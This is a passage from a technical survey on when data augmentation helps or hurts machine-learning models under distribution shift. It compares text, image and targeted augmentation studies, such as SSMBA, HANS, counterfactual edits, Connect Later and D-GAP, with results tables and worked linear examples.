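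The two styles can remain easy to tell apart, as long as style and class are separate features. Older methods such as DANN instead train a network to make source and target images indistinguishable. On DomainNet, a classifier could identify an image's style with 8% error from SwAV's representations and 14% from DANN's. Yet average target accuracy was similar, at 44.9% for SwAV and 45.8% for DANN with the same strong augmentations. Plain training reached 37.7%.

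Shen and colleagues estimated α, β and γ for 12 pairs of DomainNet styles by training classifiers to tell the groups of altered images apart. The ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy gains, though a fit to 12 points is modest evidence. To test the cause more directly, they pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which removed the images that connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

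The account may also explain SwAV's mixed results on WILDS. Colour changes probably connect images of the same tissue from different hospitals, which would raise α. Camera traps have fixed backgrounds, so crops may mostly connect different species at the same site, and the unlabelled data contains no images from the target sites. Testing this explanation would require estimates of α, β and γ for those datasets.

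## Does text augmentation help outside the training domain?

In studies that tested text augmentation in a new domain, such as another product category or style of writing, random edits and rewriting usually improved performance by at most about two percentage points. Alterations aimed at a known weakness can improve performance much more on examples with that weakness, but they may do little for other examples and sometimes hurt performance on them. The text experiments in WILDS used no augmentation, so they do not show whether it helps.

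### Random edits and rewriting

Ng and colleagues compared their method SSMBA, in which a language model fills in randomly hidden words, with EDA's word edits and with back-translation. They trained each classifier on one domain and tested it on that domain and on others.

Besides reviews, Ng and colleagues used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). The MNLI dataset contains such sentence pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls and letters. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool strong models, at three levels of difficulty. They treated these levels as domains.

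The table gives average accuracy in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD), in percent.

| Data and classifier | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, recurrent network | 70.2 / 66.2 | 67.6 / 63.6 | 70.6 / 66.5 | 71.0 / 67.3 |
| Reviews, convolutional network | 71.7 / 67.6 | 69.1 / 65.7 | 71.8 / 67.9 | 72.1 / 68.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 84.3 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 80.3 | 84.2 / 81.0 | 85.7 / 82.4 |
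| ANLI, RoBERTa | 42.5 / 43.8 | 45.6 / 42.8 | 45.9 / 42.9 | 48.5 / 43.8 |

SSMBA raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points on reviews and by 1.8 points on MNLI. It also raised in-distribution accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points on reviews and by 1.4 points on MNLI, so much of the out-of-distribution gain probably comes from a better classifier overall rather than from robustness to the change of domain.

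On ANLI, three augmentation methods improved in-distribution performance, but none improved out-of-distribution performance. SSMBA gained 6 points in-distribution and nothing out-of-distribution. EDA and back-translation gained about 3 points in-distribution but lost about 1 point out-of-distribution.

The effect can also depend on the network architecture. One pair of domains consists of film review excerpts of about 11 words and full reviews of about 300 words. With a convolutional network, EDA lowered in-distribution accuracy from 92.9% to 91.2% but raised OOD accuracy from 72.1% to 74.2%. With a recurrent network, it lowered in-distribution accuracy from 90.7% to 88.4% and OOD accuracy from 71.9% to 68.3%.

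In translation, the size of the shift limits how much augmentation can help. A German-English system trained on medical texts scored 57.0 BLEU on medical texts but only 10.2 on legal texts, film subtitles, software texts and the Koran. SSMBA raised the OOD score to 10.7 but lowered the in-distribution score to 54.9. It worked better from German into Romansh, a small Swiss language, where the OOD score on blog posts rose from 12.2 to 14.7, still far below the in-distribution score, which rose from 51.5 to 52.0.

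### Typing errors

Two papers disagree about whether training on artificial typing errors makes a translation system robust to real ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* found substantial gains on natural misspellings without much loss on clean text. It reports that in the earlier *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, systems became robust to natural misspellings only when trained on them.

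The later paper attributes the difference to the types of error. Its experiments suggest that deleting and inserting letters is essential, but the earlier paper's artificial errors never changed a word's length. Real misspellings often drop or add a letter, as in "definitly" or "untill". Mintun and colleagues similarly found that augmentation helped most with image corruptions when the training data included some alterations similar to those in the test.

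### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A model can score well on MNLI without relying much on grammar. The people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses often reused words from the premise when they needed an entailed sentence. As a result, when every word of a hypothesis in the training data also appears in the premise, the correct label is nearly always "entailment".

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test set that detects this shortcut. Its pairs come from templates, and in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis despite the overlap. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer". Two further groups of pairs test special cases of overlap:

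- Subsequence pairs, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted".
- Constituent pairs, in which the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause that follows "unless".

A BERT model trained on MNLI is 84% accurate on MNLI, but on HANS it almost always answers "entailment". *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations. BERT might not represent the necessary syntax, or it might represent it but not learn to use it, because word order matters in so few MNLI examples. If the second explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others.

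To test this, they swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI and paired each original sentence with its swapped version, labeling the pair "neutral". For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." Some of these labels are wrong, because a sentence like "The buyer met the seller" entails "The seller met the buyer."

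Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's 297,000 training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On overlap pairs without entailment, accuracy rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73%, respectively. On pairs with a swapped subject and object, it rose from 19% to 100% with 405 added examples. Other constructions also improved. With 1,215 examples, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%. BERT therefore seems to have encoded much of the necessary information before augmentation.

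These figures leave out the pairs for which "entailment" is correct. The table shows accuracy before and after adding 1,215 examples, with an average that gives both answers equal weight. Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on this average.

| HANS pairs | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, all constructions | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 62% → 75% |
| Word overlap, passive sentences only | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
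| Subsequence | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
| Constituent | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 57.5% |

The average for overlap pairs rose by 13 points, far less than the 45-point gain on non-entailed pairs. On subsequence and constituent pairs, the model mostly answered "entailment" less often and hardly improved at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. On passive sentences, it did worse than guessing. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent passives poorly, in which case a few hundred examples would not be enough.

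All the added pairs have the label "neutral", which may be why the model began to predict "entailment" too rarely. A mixed set of 405 pairs, combining swapped sentences with passive versions, some of which are entailed, supports this explanation. With this set, accuracy on overlap pairs was 64% for non-entailed pairs and 92% for entailed ones. Accuracy on all of HANS was 65%, compared with 63% for the same number of swapped sentences alone. Shuffling the words at random and assigning random labels did not help, so the grammatical change seems to matter.

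HANS is a synthetic test with simple sentences, so these gains do not show that the model would do better on, say, legal documents. The same doubt applies to gains from training on examples from HANS's own templates. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* found that this training helped a lot on short sentences from a different overlap test, but only modestly on long ones.

### Counterfactual augmentation of film reviews

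Label-preserving alterations teach a model which differences to ignore, while counterfactual augmentation makes the fewest edits that will change the label, to show the model which differences matter. For example, the positive review "The lead is great and the film is not dull" might become the negative review "The lead is awful and the film is dull". Words that stay the same, such as "lead" and "film", now occur once with each label, so they no longer help to predict it.

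Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to edit IMDb film reviews in this way. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. They compared models trained on about 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test data | Recurrent network, originals only | Recurrent network, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
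|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (in-distribution) | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 59.6 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews (OOD) | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts (OOD) | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews (OOD) | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

BERT lost 1.7 points in-distribution but gained 3.6 to 5.1 points on the three other domains, so better in-distribution performance cannot explain the gain. The edited reviews helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of five classifier types and three out-of-distribution datasets.

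The edits seem to work by removing spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Linear classifiers trained only on original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Workers had no reason to change these words, so the words no longer predicted the label once the edited copies were added. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) reports that adding noise to the edited passages hurt classifiers more than adding it elsewhere, which is further evidence that workers edit the right words.

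Comparing training sets of equal size favours the edits, though, because an edited review costs much more than another ordinary IMDb review, which already comes with a rating. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews was 93.2% accurate on film reviews, far better than when trained on 1,700 originals and their edits. The comparison outside the training domain covers only the small training sets, so it does not show whether the edits would still help with 19,000 ordinary reviews.

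### Why the gains disappear in natural language inference

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset whose premises describe scenes. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original pairs, on the same pairs combined with their edited versions (8,300 in total), and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested each model on MNLI, the OOD dataset. The combined set worked better than the 1,700 originals alone but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs.

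In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that the result also depends on pretraining. The table combines their OOD results with in-distribution results from Kaushik and colleagues, who reported them only for BERT.

| Test | Model | Ordinary SNLI pairs | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | BERT | 77.8% | 73.5% |
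| MNLI (OOD) | BERT | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| MNLI (OOD) | RoBERTa | 73.8% | 70.0% |

BERT lost over 4 points in distribution, and its half-point gain out of distribution is within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, lost nearly 4 points out of distribution.

Edited pairs repeat most of the original wording, so they contain less variety. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the edited dataset and 60,200 in the ordinary one. Writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, so the researchers see no clear value in paying for edits as training data.

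Editing can also introduce new shortcuts. In SNLI, a hypothesis with "not" or "no" is usually a contradiction, and the edited data made this association stronger. Joshi and He tested models on hypotheses that contain a negation but do not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on the edited data. The edits also strengthened the association between word overlap and entailment, and accuracy on the HANS pairs without entailment was below 10% after either kind of training. General instructions to edit sentences evidently did not address the word-overlap shortcut, which Min and colleagues targeted with a few hundred examples.

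### How incomplete edits can teach a model to ignore reliable features

Joshi and He argue that people who edit a text usually change only some of the features that determine its label. The features they leave alone then look as useless as the spurious ones. An invented example with film reviews shows how this works. Suppose that half the reviews are positive and that each review has three features:

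- An adjective, such as "great" or "awful", which matches the label in 75% of reviews.
- A recommendation, "see it" or "skip it", which matches the label in 85%.
- A genre, romance for positive and horror for negative reviews, which matches in 80% of the training reviews but only 50% of reviews in a new domain.

Suppose also that the three features vary independently among reviews with the same label. The adjective and recommendation are reliable, while the genre is spurious.

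Now an editor copies every review and flips the label and the adjective in each copy, leaving the rest unchanged. The adjective still matches the label in 75% of reviews, because both were flipped. The recommendation matches the label in 85% of the originals but only 15% of the copies, or 50% overall. The genre matches in 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies, which is also 50% overall. The best classifier for the combined dataset uses only the adjective.

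Without the copies, the best classifier follows the majority of the three features. If the genre matches the label in a share g of reviews, the accuracy of this classifier is

0.75 × 0.85 + (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) × g = 0.6375 + 0.325 × g

The first term covers reviews in which both reliable features are right. The second covers reviews in which only one is right, so the prediction depends on the genre.

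| Training data | Features used | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | all three | 90% | 80% |
| With copies that change the adjective | adjective | 75% | 75% |
| With copies that change the adjective and recommendation | adjective and recommendation | 85% | 85% |

Incomplete editing removes both the spurious feature and the best reliable one, so accuracy falls in both domains. Complete editing gives the best result in the new domain. Incomplete editing can still help if the spurious feature is misleading enough. If the genre matched the label in fewer than about 35% of reviews in the new domain, the classifier that uses only the adjective would do better than the one trained on original reviews.

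Joshi and He prove a similar result for a linear model, in which changing too few of the reliable features can be worse than no augmentation. To test this, they trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. The comparison model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on test pairs with different types of edit.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
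|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words improved performance on the same type of edit but worsened it on the other types shown here. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because phrase replacement includes many kinds of change.

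The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a text. There, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. For example, accuracy on changes to numbers and quantities rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Incomplete edits therefore do not always make a model ignore the other reliable features.

OOD accuracy on MNLI also rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. With all types included, training on edited data gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary SNLI pairs when the training set was small, but lower accuracy above about 2,000 examples. More ordinary data adds new reliable features, while more edits may only repeat the same few types of change.

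This may explain why counterfactual augmentation worked better for film reviews. A long review usually contains several judgements, and an editor has to change most of them to reverse its overall sentiment. In a short sentence pair, changing "eating" to "drinking" may be enough to change the label, and the model learns nothing about numbers or places from that edit. The film-review experiments also used small training sets, where edits seem to help most.

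### Pretraining reduces the room for improvement

Pretraining can improve OOD performance far more than most of these alterations. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared older text models with the pretrained transformers of the time on seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. On a sentence-similarity task, a recurrent network's score fell by over 35% in a new domain, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on them, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, so there was almost no OOD loss for augmentation to recover.

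Larger versions of the same model lost at least as much accuracy out of distribution, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data than BERT, was more robust. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because some older word representations were trained on far more text than BERT. HANS shows that a model can lose little accuracy between MNLI genres without having learned the task, because the same word-overlap shortcut works in all of them.

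These models are old, and newer ones have had much more pretraining. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the 2026 survey, says EDA can harm large language models because it uses words unnaturally and breaks connections between distant words.

### Does text written by language models add variety or knowledge?

Language models can write much more varied examples than EDA, which could help a classifier in two ways. The classifier sees the same opinion in many different wordings, and it can learn things that are not in the original training data. For example, a language model might write headphone reviews for a classifier trained on reviews of kitchen appliances, and some of them might complain that the headphones are too quiet. The classifier would then be learning about headphones from the language model, and it might be simpler to use the language model to classify the reviews.

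The SSMBA experiments suggest that more varied training text can help on its own. On MNLI, the model that generated the new examples and the classifier both started from the same pretrained RoBERTa network, so the generated examples could not add knowledge from extra pretraining. Augmentation still raised OOD accuracy by 1.8 points.

For reviews of baby products, Ng and colleagues used a classifier without pretraining, which could have gained knowledge from the model that generated the augmented text. But generators with 125 million and 355 million parameters both raised OOD accuracy by 0.78 points, and one with 82 million raised it by 0.73. Generating more copies of each review and allowing less likely words each increased the gain. These results also suggest that variety in the generated text helps, although even the smallest generator was trained on far more text than the classifier, so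 its knowledge may have contributed.

SSMBA helped on these reviews even when it altered 95% of the words. With so little of the original text left, the useful information probably came from the pseudo-labels, which a classifier trained on the original reviews had assigned to the new text. On natural language inference, however, heavy alteration made results worse than no augmentation.

Language models can also write counterfactual examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allowed larger changes than the minimal edits that workers made, and training on its examples could outperform training on theirs on OOD data. *CREST* (2023) found that adding model-written counterfactuals equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every OOD dataset, and by more than human edits did, but at 85%, OOD accuracy began to fall. A few new examples may weaken spurious correlations, but from a large number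 the classifier could learn patterns specific to the model that wrote them.

More recent work bears on the question only indirectly. In Inoshita's comparison, none of six methods based on language models clearly beat repeating real examples. This suggests that varied text is not enough by itself, but the comparison concerns rare classes rather than new domains. *CIEGAD* (2025) cites a survey which found that most such methods ignore how well the generated text matches real data, and proposes directing generation towards kinds of text that the training set lacks. If a language model has to invent those texts, their value will depend on what the model has learned about the new domain. To separate this effect from that of variety, researchers would need to compare models of different ability that generate equally varied text, and test each model as a classifier in the new domain.

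## Why does augmentation help under some shifts and do harm under others?

Whether an augmentation helps under a shift depends largely on which features it makes useless for prediction. A small linear example shows this with exact numbers. A model has to predict a number y, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from two features:

r = y + noise of variance 1
s = y + noise of variance 0.25

The feature r is reliable, because its relation to y never changes. The feature s is spurious: after the shift its sign reverses, so that s = −y + noise. The model predicts a × r + b × s, and plain training chooses the weights a and b with the smallest mean squared error on the training data. With unlimited data, they solve

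2a + b = 1
a + 1.25b = 1

which gives a = 1/6 and b = 4/6. The model relies mostly on s because s is the less noisy feature in training. Its error is

before the shift: (1 − a − b)² + a² + 0.25b² ≈ 0.17
after the shift: (1 − a + b)² + a² + 0.25b² ≈ 2.39

Always predicting zero would have an error of 1, so after the shift the model is worse than useless.

Now suppose an augmentation randomises a feature by giving each training copy the feature's value from another example. The feature no longer predicts y, so its weight falls to zero.

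| Feature randomised | Weight on r | Weight on s | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one unrelated to y | 1/6 | 4/6 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| Spurious (s) | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reliable (r) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Randomising s removes the effect of the shift but triples the in-distribution error. Randomising r makes the model worse both with and without the shift, much as incomplete counterfactual edits can do for text. Anyone who compared the two augmentations on in-distribution data would choose to randomise r, even though randomising s is the one that protects against the shift.

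The result of weak augmentation falls in between. Adding noise of variance 1 to s during training, instead of randomising s completely, gives errors of 0.28 before the shift and 1.01 after it.

The size of the shift matters too. If s became c × y plus the same noise, plain training would still have the lower error as long as c stayed above about 0.35. Randomising a feature therefore makes sense only if its relation to the label is likely to change a lot.

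### Targeted augmentation

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, turned this idea into a rule for designing augmentations. Only some of the features that vary between domains (such as cameras or hospitals) are spurious. In camera-trap photographs, the position of the trees is no general guide to which animal is present, but the habitat is, because wild African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. A targeted augmentation randomises the spurious features that vary between domains and keeps the informative ones.

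Their theorem concerns a linear model in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label across all possible domains, rather than reversing their correlation with it. In a small set of training domains, they correlate with the label by chance. For example, if the camera beside a crooked tree happens to photograph mostly elephants, a model can learn to associate the tree with elephants. Training on photographs from more cameras will correct this, but adding photographs from the same camera won't.

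Let D be the number of training domains and p the number of dimensions that the domain-dependent features have. Let E be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, from ignoring all of these features. With unlimited examples from each domain, the average extra error on new domains is

no augmentation, or a generic one: at least E × (1 − D/p), if D is smaller than p
randomising all domain-dependent features: exactly E
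targeted augmentation: at most a quantity that shrinks roughly like log(D)/D

The last bound holds once D is large enough compared with the number of reliable dimensions. A "generic" augmentation here varies only features unrelated to both label and domain, such as the direction an animal faces. One of Gao and colleagues' simulations has 5 reliable and 500 spurious dimensions. With 50 training domains, a model without targeted augmentation would keep at least 90% of E, no matter how many examples it had.

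Generic augmentation did help in the simulations when data were scarce. With 5,000 examples in total, it kept the model from memorising individual examples and reduced error on new domains, but with 100,000 it made no difference. This may be one reason generic augmentations help on some real datasets and not others.

The theorem assumes that new domains come from the same population as the training domains, so it applies to an average new camera rather than an unusually different one. It also assumes that someone already knows which features are spurious.

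Gao and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets:

- For animals in camera-trap photographs, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another training camera, but only one that had also photographed that species. This changes the trees and roughly preserves the habitat.
- For tumours in tissue images, they randomly varied the strength of the two dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue. This changes the colour but not the shape of the cells.
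- For bird calls, they pasted each call into another recording from the same region and varied the result to imitate different microphone settings.

The table gives in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. LISA applies mixup or CutMix to examples of the same class from different domains.

| Training method | Animals (F1) | Tumours (accuracy) | Bird calls (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 / 30.2 | 89.3 / 65.2 | 70.0 / 27.8 |
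| RandAugment | 48.9 / 33.3 | 94.9 / 75.3 | – |
| mixup | 45.5 / 28.9 | 86.9 / 69.4 | 74.0 / 26.3 |
| CutMix | 45.2 / 28.4 | 84.7 / 60.9 | – |
| LISA | 45.4 / 29.6 | 91.0 / 73.6 | 69.7 / 29.4 |
| Targeted augmentation | 50.2 / 36.5 | 96.7 / 90.5 | 75.6 / 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation had the best OOD score on all three datasets. On the animal photographs, it also provided effective robustness, meaning its OOD score was higher than expected from its in-distribution score. Generic augmentations improved OOD scores on these photographs only about as much as expected from their in-distribution scores.

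The 15-point lead over RandAugment on tumours is probably overstated, though. In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, RandAugment with Cutout reached 82.0% on the same task, which would cut the lead to about 8 points.

CutMix lowered the OOD score on both image datasets. Gao and colleagues suggest that mixing images can damage reliable features, for example by combining differently shaped cells. But mixup raised OOD accuracy on the tumour data, and CutMix's 4.3-point drop there is not much larger than the standard errors of 2.2 and 2.6 points.

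Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any training camera to test whether keeping the habitat matters. The OOD score was 34.7, compared with 36.5 for habitat-matched backgrounds and 30.2 without augmentation. About 70% of the gain therefore came from changing the background, and the rest from matching the habitat. On bird calls, ignoring the region lowered the OOD score from 37.8 to 33.7 but left the in-distribution score almost unchanged (76.0 against 75.6), so an in-distribution test would not have shown the drop.

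### Connect Later: adding pretraining

Targeted augmentation needs no data from the new domains. If unlabelled data from them are available, pretraining can use them as well. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, pretrain a network with generic alterations such as cropping or masking, then fine-tune it on labelled data with a targeted augmentation. They also give a recipe for designing one:

1. Find a feature z that differs between the labelled data and the new data.
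2. Estimate which values of z are common in the new data.
3. Write a program that changes an example's z to a chosen value and leaves the rest alone.
4. For each training example, draw a new value of z and apply the program.

One of their tasks is to classify astronomical objects from their changing brightness. Experts have labelled mostly near, bright objects, while most of the unlabelled ones are far away and faint. The feature z is redshift, which increases with distance. The augmentation gives an object with a redshift of 0.2 a new value between 0.19 and 0.8 and calculates how its light would appear at that redshift.

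| Training method | Animals (OOD F1) | Tumours (OOD accuracy) | Astronomical objects (OOD accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 |
| Both (Connect Later) | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |

On astronomical objects, pretraining and targeted augmentation each gained 6 to 7 points alone, but together they gained almost 19. Qu and Xie's explanation is that augmentation can't turn labelled examples into every kind of new example, while pretraining groups similar examples together, so labels can spread to the examples that augmentation can't produce. On animals, adding pretraining to targeted augmentation gained only 0.8 points, which is within measurement uncertainty.

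Qu and Xie use an account by Shen and colleagues to explain why pretraining has a weak effect on animals. In that account, pretraining transfers only if altered images are easier to confuse when they share just a class (α) or just a domain (β) than when they share neither (γ), so α and β must each exceed γ. The estimates for tumours meet both conditions (α = 0.160, β = 0.198, γ = 0.152), but for animals β is slightly too small (α = 0.116, β = 0.071, γ = 0.076).

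This only weakly supports the account, because the difference between 0.071 and 0.076 is tiny and each value is an average over only 15 pairs of groups. The estimates are evidence against the idea that cropping mainly makes different species at the same camera look alike, since β would then be large. A simpler possible explanation is that the tumour network was pretrained on unlabelled tissue images, while the animal network was pretrained on ImageNet and so had no chance to learn what the new cameras' images have in common.

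Targeted augmentation also helps networks with much more pretraining. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned web images, targeted augmentation raised the OOD score from 43.5 to 45.5 on animals and from 96.0 to 97.1 on tumours. These gains are much smaller than for networks with less pretraining.

### D-GAP: can a program find the right feature?

Designing a targeted augmentation takes expert knowledge, and pasting animals also requires their outlines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, try to avoid this by letting the network's own sensitivity determine what to alter. Their method works on the waves that make up an image, each of which has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the information about outlines, while amplitude has more to do with colour, contrast and texture. D-GAP alters a labelled image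 in four steps:

1. Pick an unlabelled image from the new domain.
2. For each frequency, calculate how strongly a small change in the labelled image's amplitude would affect the network's loss.
3. Replace part of each amplitude with the other image's amplitude, using a larger share where the network is more sensitive, and keep the original phases.
4. Blend the result with a simple pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images, to restore fine detail.

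The altered image keeps the label of the original. Wang and colleagues report out-of-distribution scores of 36.8 on animals (level with Connect Later's 36.9), 96.4 on tumours (slightly above Connect Later's 94.9) and 40.7 on bird calls. The comparison with Gao and colleagues' augmentations is less fair, because those use no images from the new domain.

The sensitivity calculation accounts for only a small part of these gains. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule that mixes low frequencies, the scores were 36.0, 96.1 and 38.4. The calculation also makes each training step take about 3.7 times as long as in plain training. Pixel blending alone lowered OOD accuracy on tumours from 91.4% to 69.8%, so a mixture that helps as a small part of an augmentation method can do serious harm when used alone.

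High sensitivity also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. In the linear example, the method would correctly pick s, because the model relies more on s than on r. If the two noise levels were swapped, the model would rely more on r, and the method would alter the reliable feature most.

Wang and colleagues tested their assumption by comparing the most sensitive frequencies in pairs of images. If sensitivity reflects the domain, these frequencies should overlap more for two images from the same domain than for two of the same class. For the top tenth of frequencies in a set of galaxy images, the overlap was 0.555 for the same domain and 0.545 for the same class. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

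### Correct labels can still raise error

Adding correctly labelled examples can raise error even on ordinary data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues prove this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) for linear models with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

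Their example has three inputs. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₃, so x₂ is irrelevant, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with the label 2. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 2). An augmentation then adds the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 2. The weights on x₁ and x₂ must now add up to 2, and the smallest such weights are 1 and 1. This moves the weight on x₁ closer to its true value of 2, but moves the weight on x₂ away from its true value of 0.

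If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances v₁ and v₂, the error on ordinary data is

without the added example: 4v₁
with the added example: v₁ + v₂

The added example therefore raises the error whenever v₂ is more than three times v₁. With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10, the error rises from 4 to 11.

Raghunathan and colleagues identify conditions that rule out such harm. One is that all inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance. If both variances in the example were 1, the error would fall from 4 to 2. Another is that the augmented data determine every weight. Adding (1, −1, 0), whose correct label is also 2, would leave (2, 0, 2) as the only possible weights and reduce the error to zero. This harm should therefore shrink as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy on unaltered images caused by adversarial training did shrink with more labelled data.

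Their remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data. A plainly trained model first predicts labels for the unlabelled examples. The final model has to fit the labelled and augmented examples while staying close to those predictions. With many unlabelled inputs in the example, a mistake in the weight on x₂ would cause large deviations from the predictions, because x₂ varies so much. The best compromise has weights of about 1.82 on x₁ and 0.18 on x₂, and its error is 0.36, compared with 4 for the plain model and 11 for the augmented one.

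Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear models with noise-free labels, this method never has higher ordinary error than plain training. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both ordinary and worst-case accuracy compared with adversarial training alone, especially when labels were scarce. The guarantee assumes that the unlabelled data come from the same source as the labelled data. Under a distribution shift, the plain model's predictions may be badly wrong, as many pseudo-labels probably were in WILDS.

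### Alterations that change the label

Other alterations do harm because they make labels wrong. The AugMix paper's example is a colour swap that turns one kind of bird into another. If two species differ only in colour and the swap affects 10% of the training copies, colour still matches the label in the other 90%, so a network can learn to classify unaltered birds correctly, though with less confidence. If the swap affects half of the copies, colour no longer predicts the species. The same swap would be harmless if the task were to tell birds from aeroplanes.

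### Losses in single classes

An augmentation can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on particular classes. Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found that strong random cropping lowered accuracy on single ImageNet classes by up to 20%. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) examines the cause.

One study trained ResNet-50 networks with different limits on how small a crop could be. In the strongest setting, which is also the usual one, a crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to label wheels as "car", so accuracy on ImageNet's separate "wheel" class falls.

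This explains why an earlier fix failed. Balestriero and colleagues augmented only the classes that benefited, but accuracy on the other classes still fell. Leaving photographs of wheels uncropped doesn't help if crops of cars still look like wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the augmentation of the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often, such as "car", and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%.

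Many of the apparent losses arise because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, even if several objects are visible or two names would fit. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with labels that allow several correct answers. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. Under the original labels, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% with stronger cropping, but under the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

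Even these figures may be somewhat too high. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so 4 points correspond to two images. Each class is also compared against its best crop setting, which can make random variation look like a loss.

Other augmentations can also have uneven effects. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines methods that mix images and looks for an augmentation that minimises the differences between classes. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes another remedy and measures success by how much augmentation widens the range of accuracy across classes. This measure can be misleading because the range also widens if the best classes improve and the worst stay the same.

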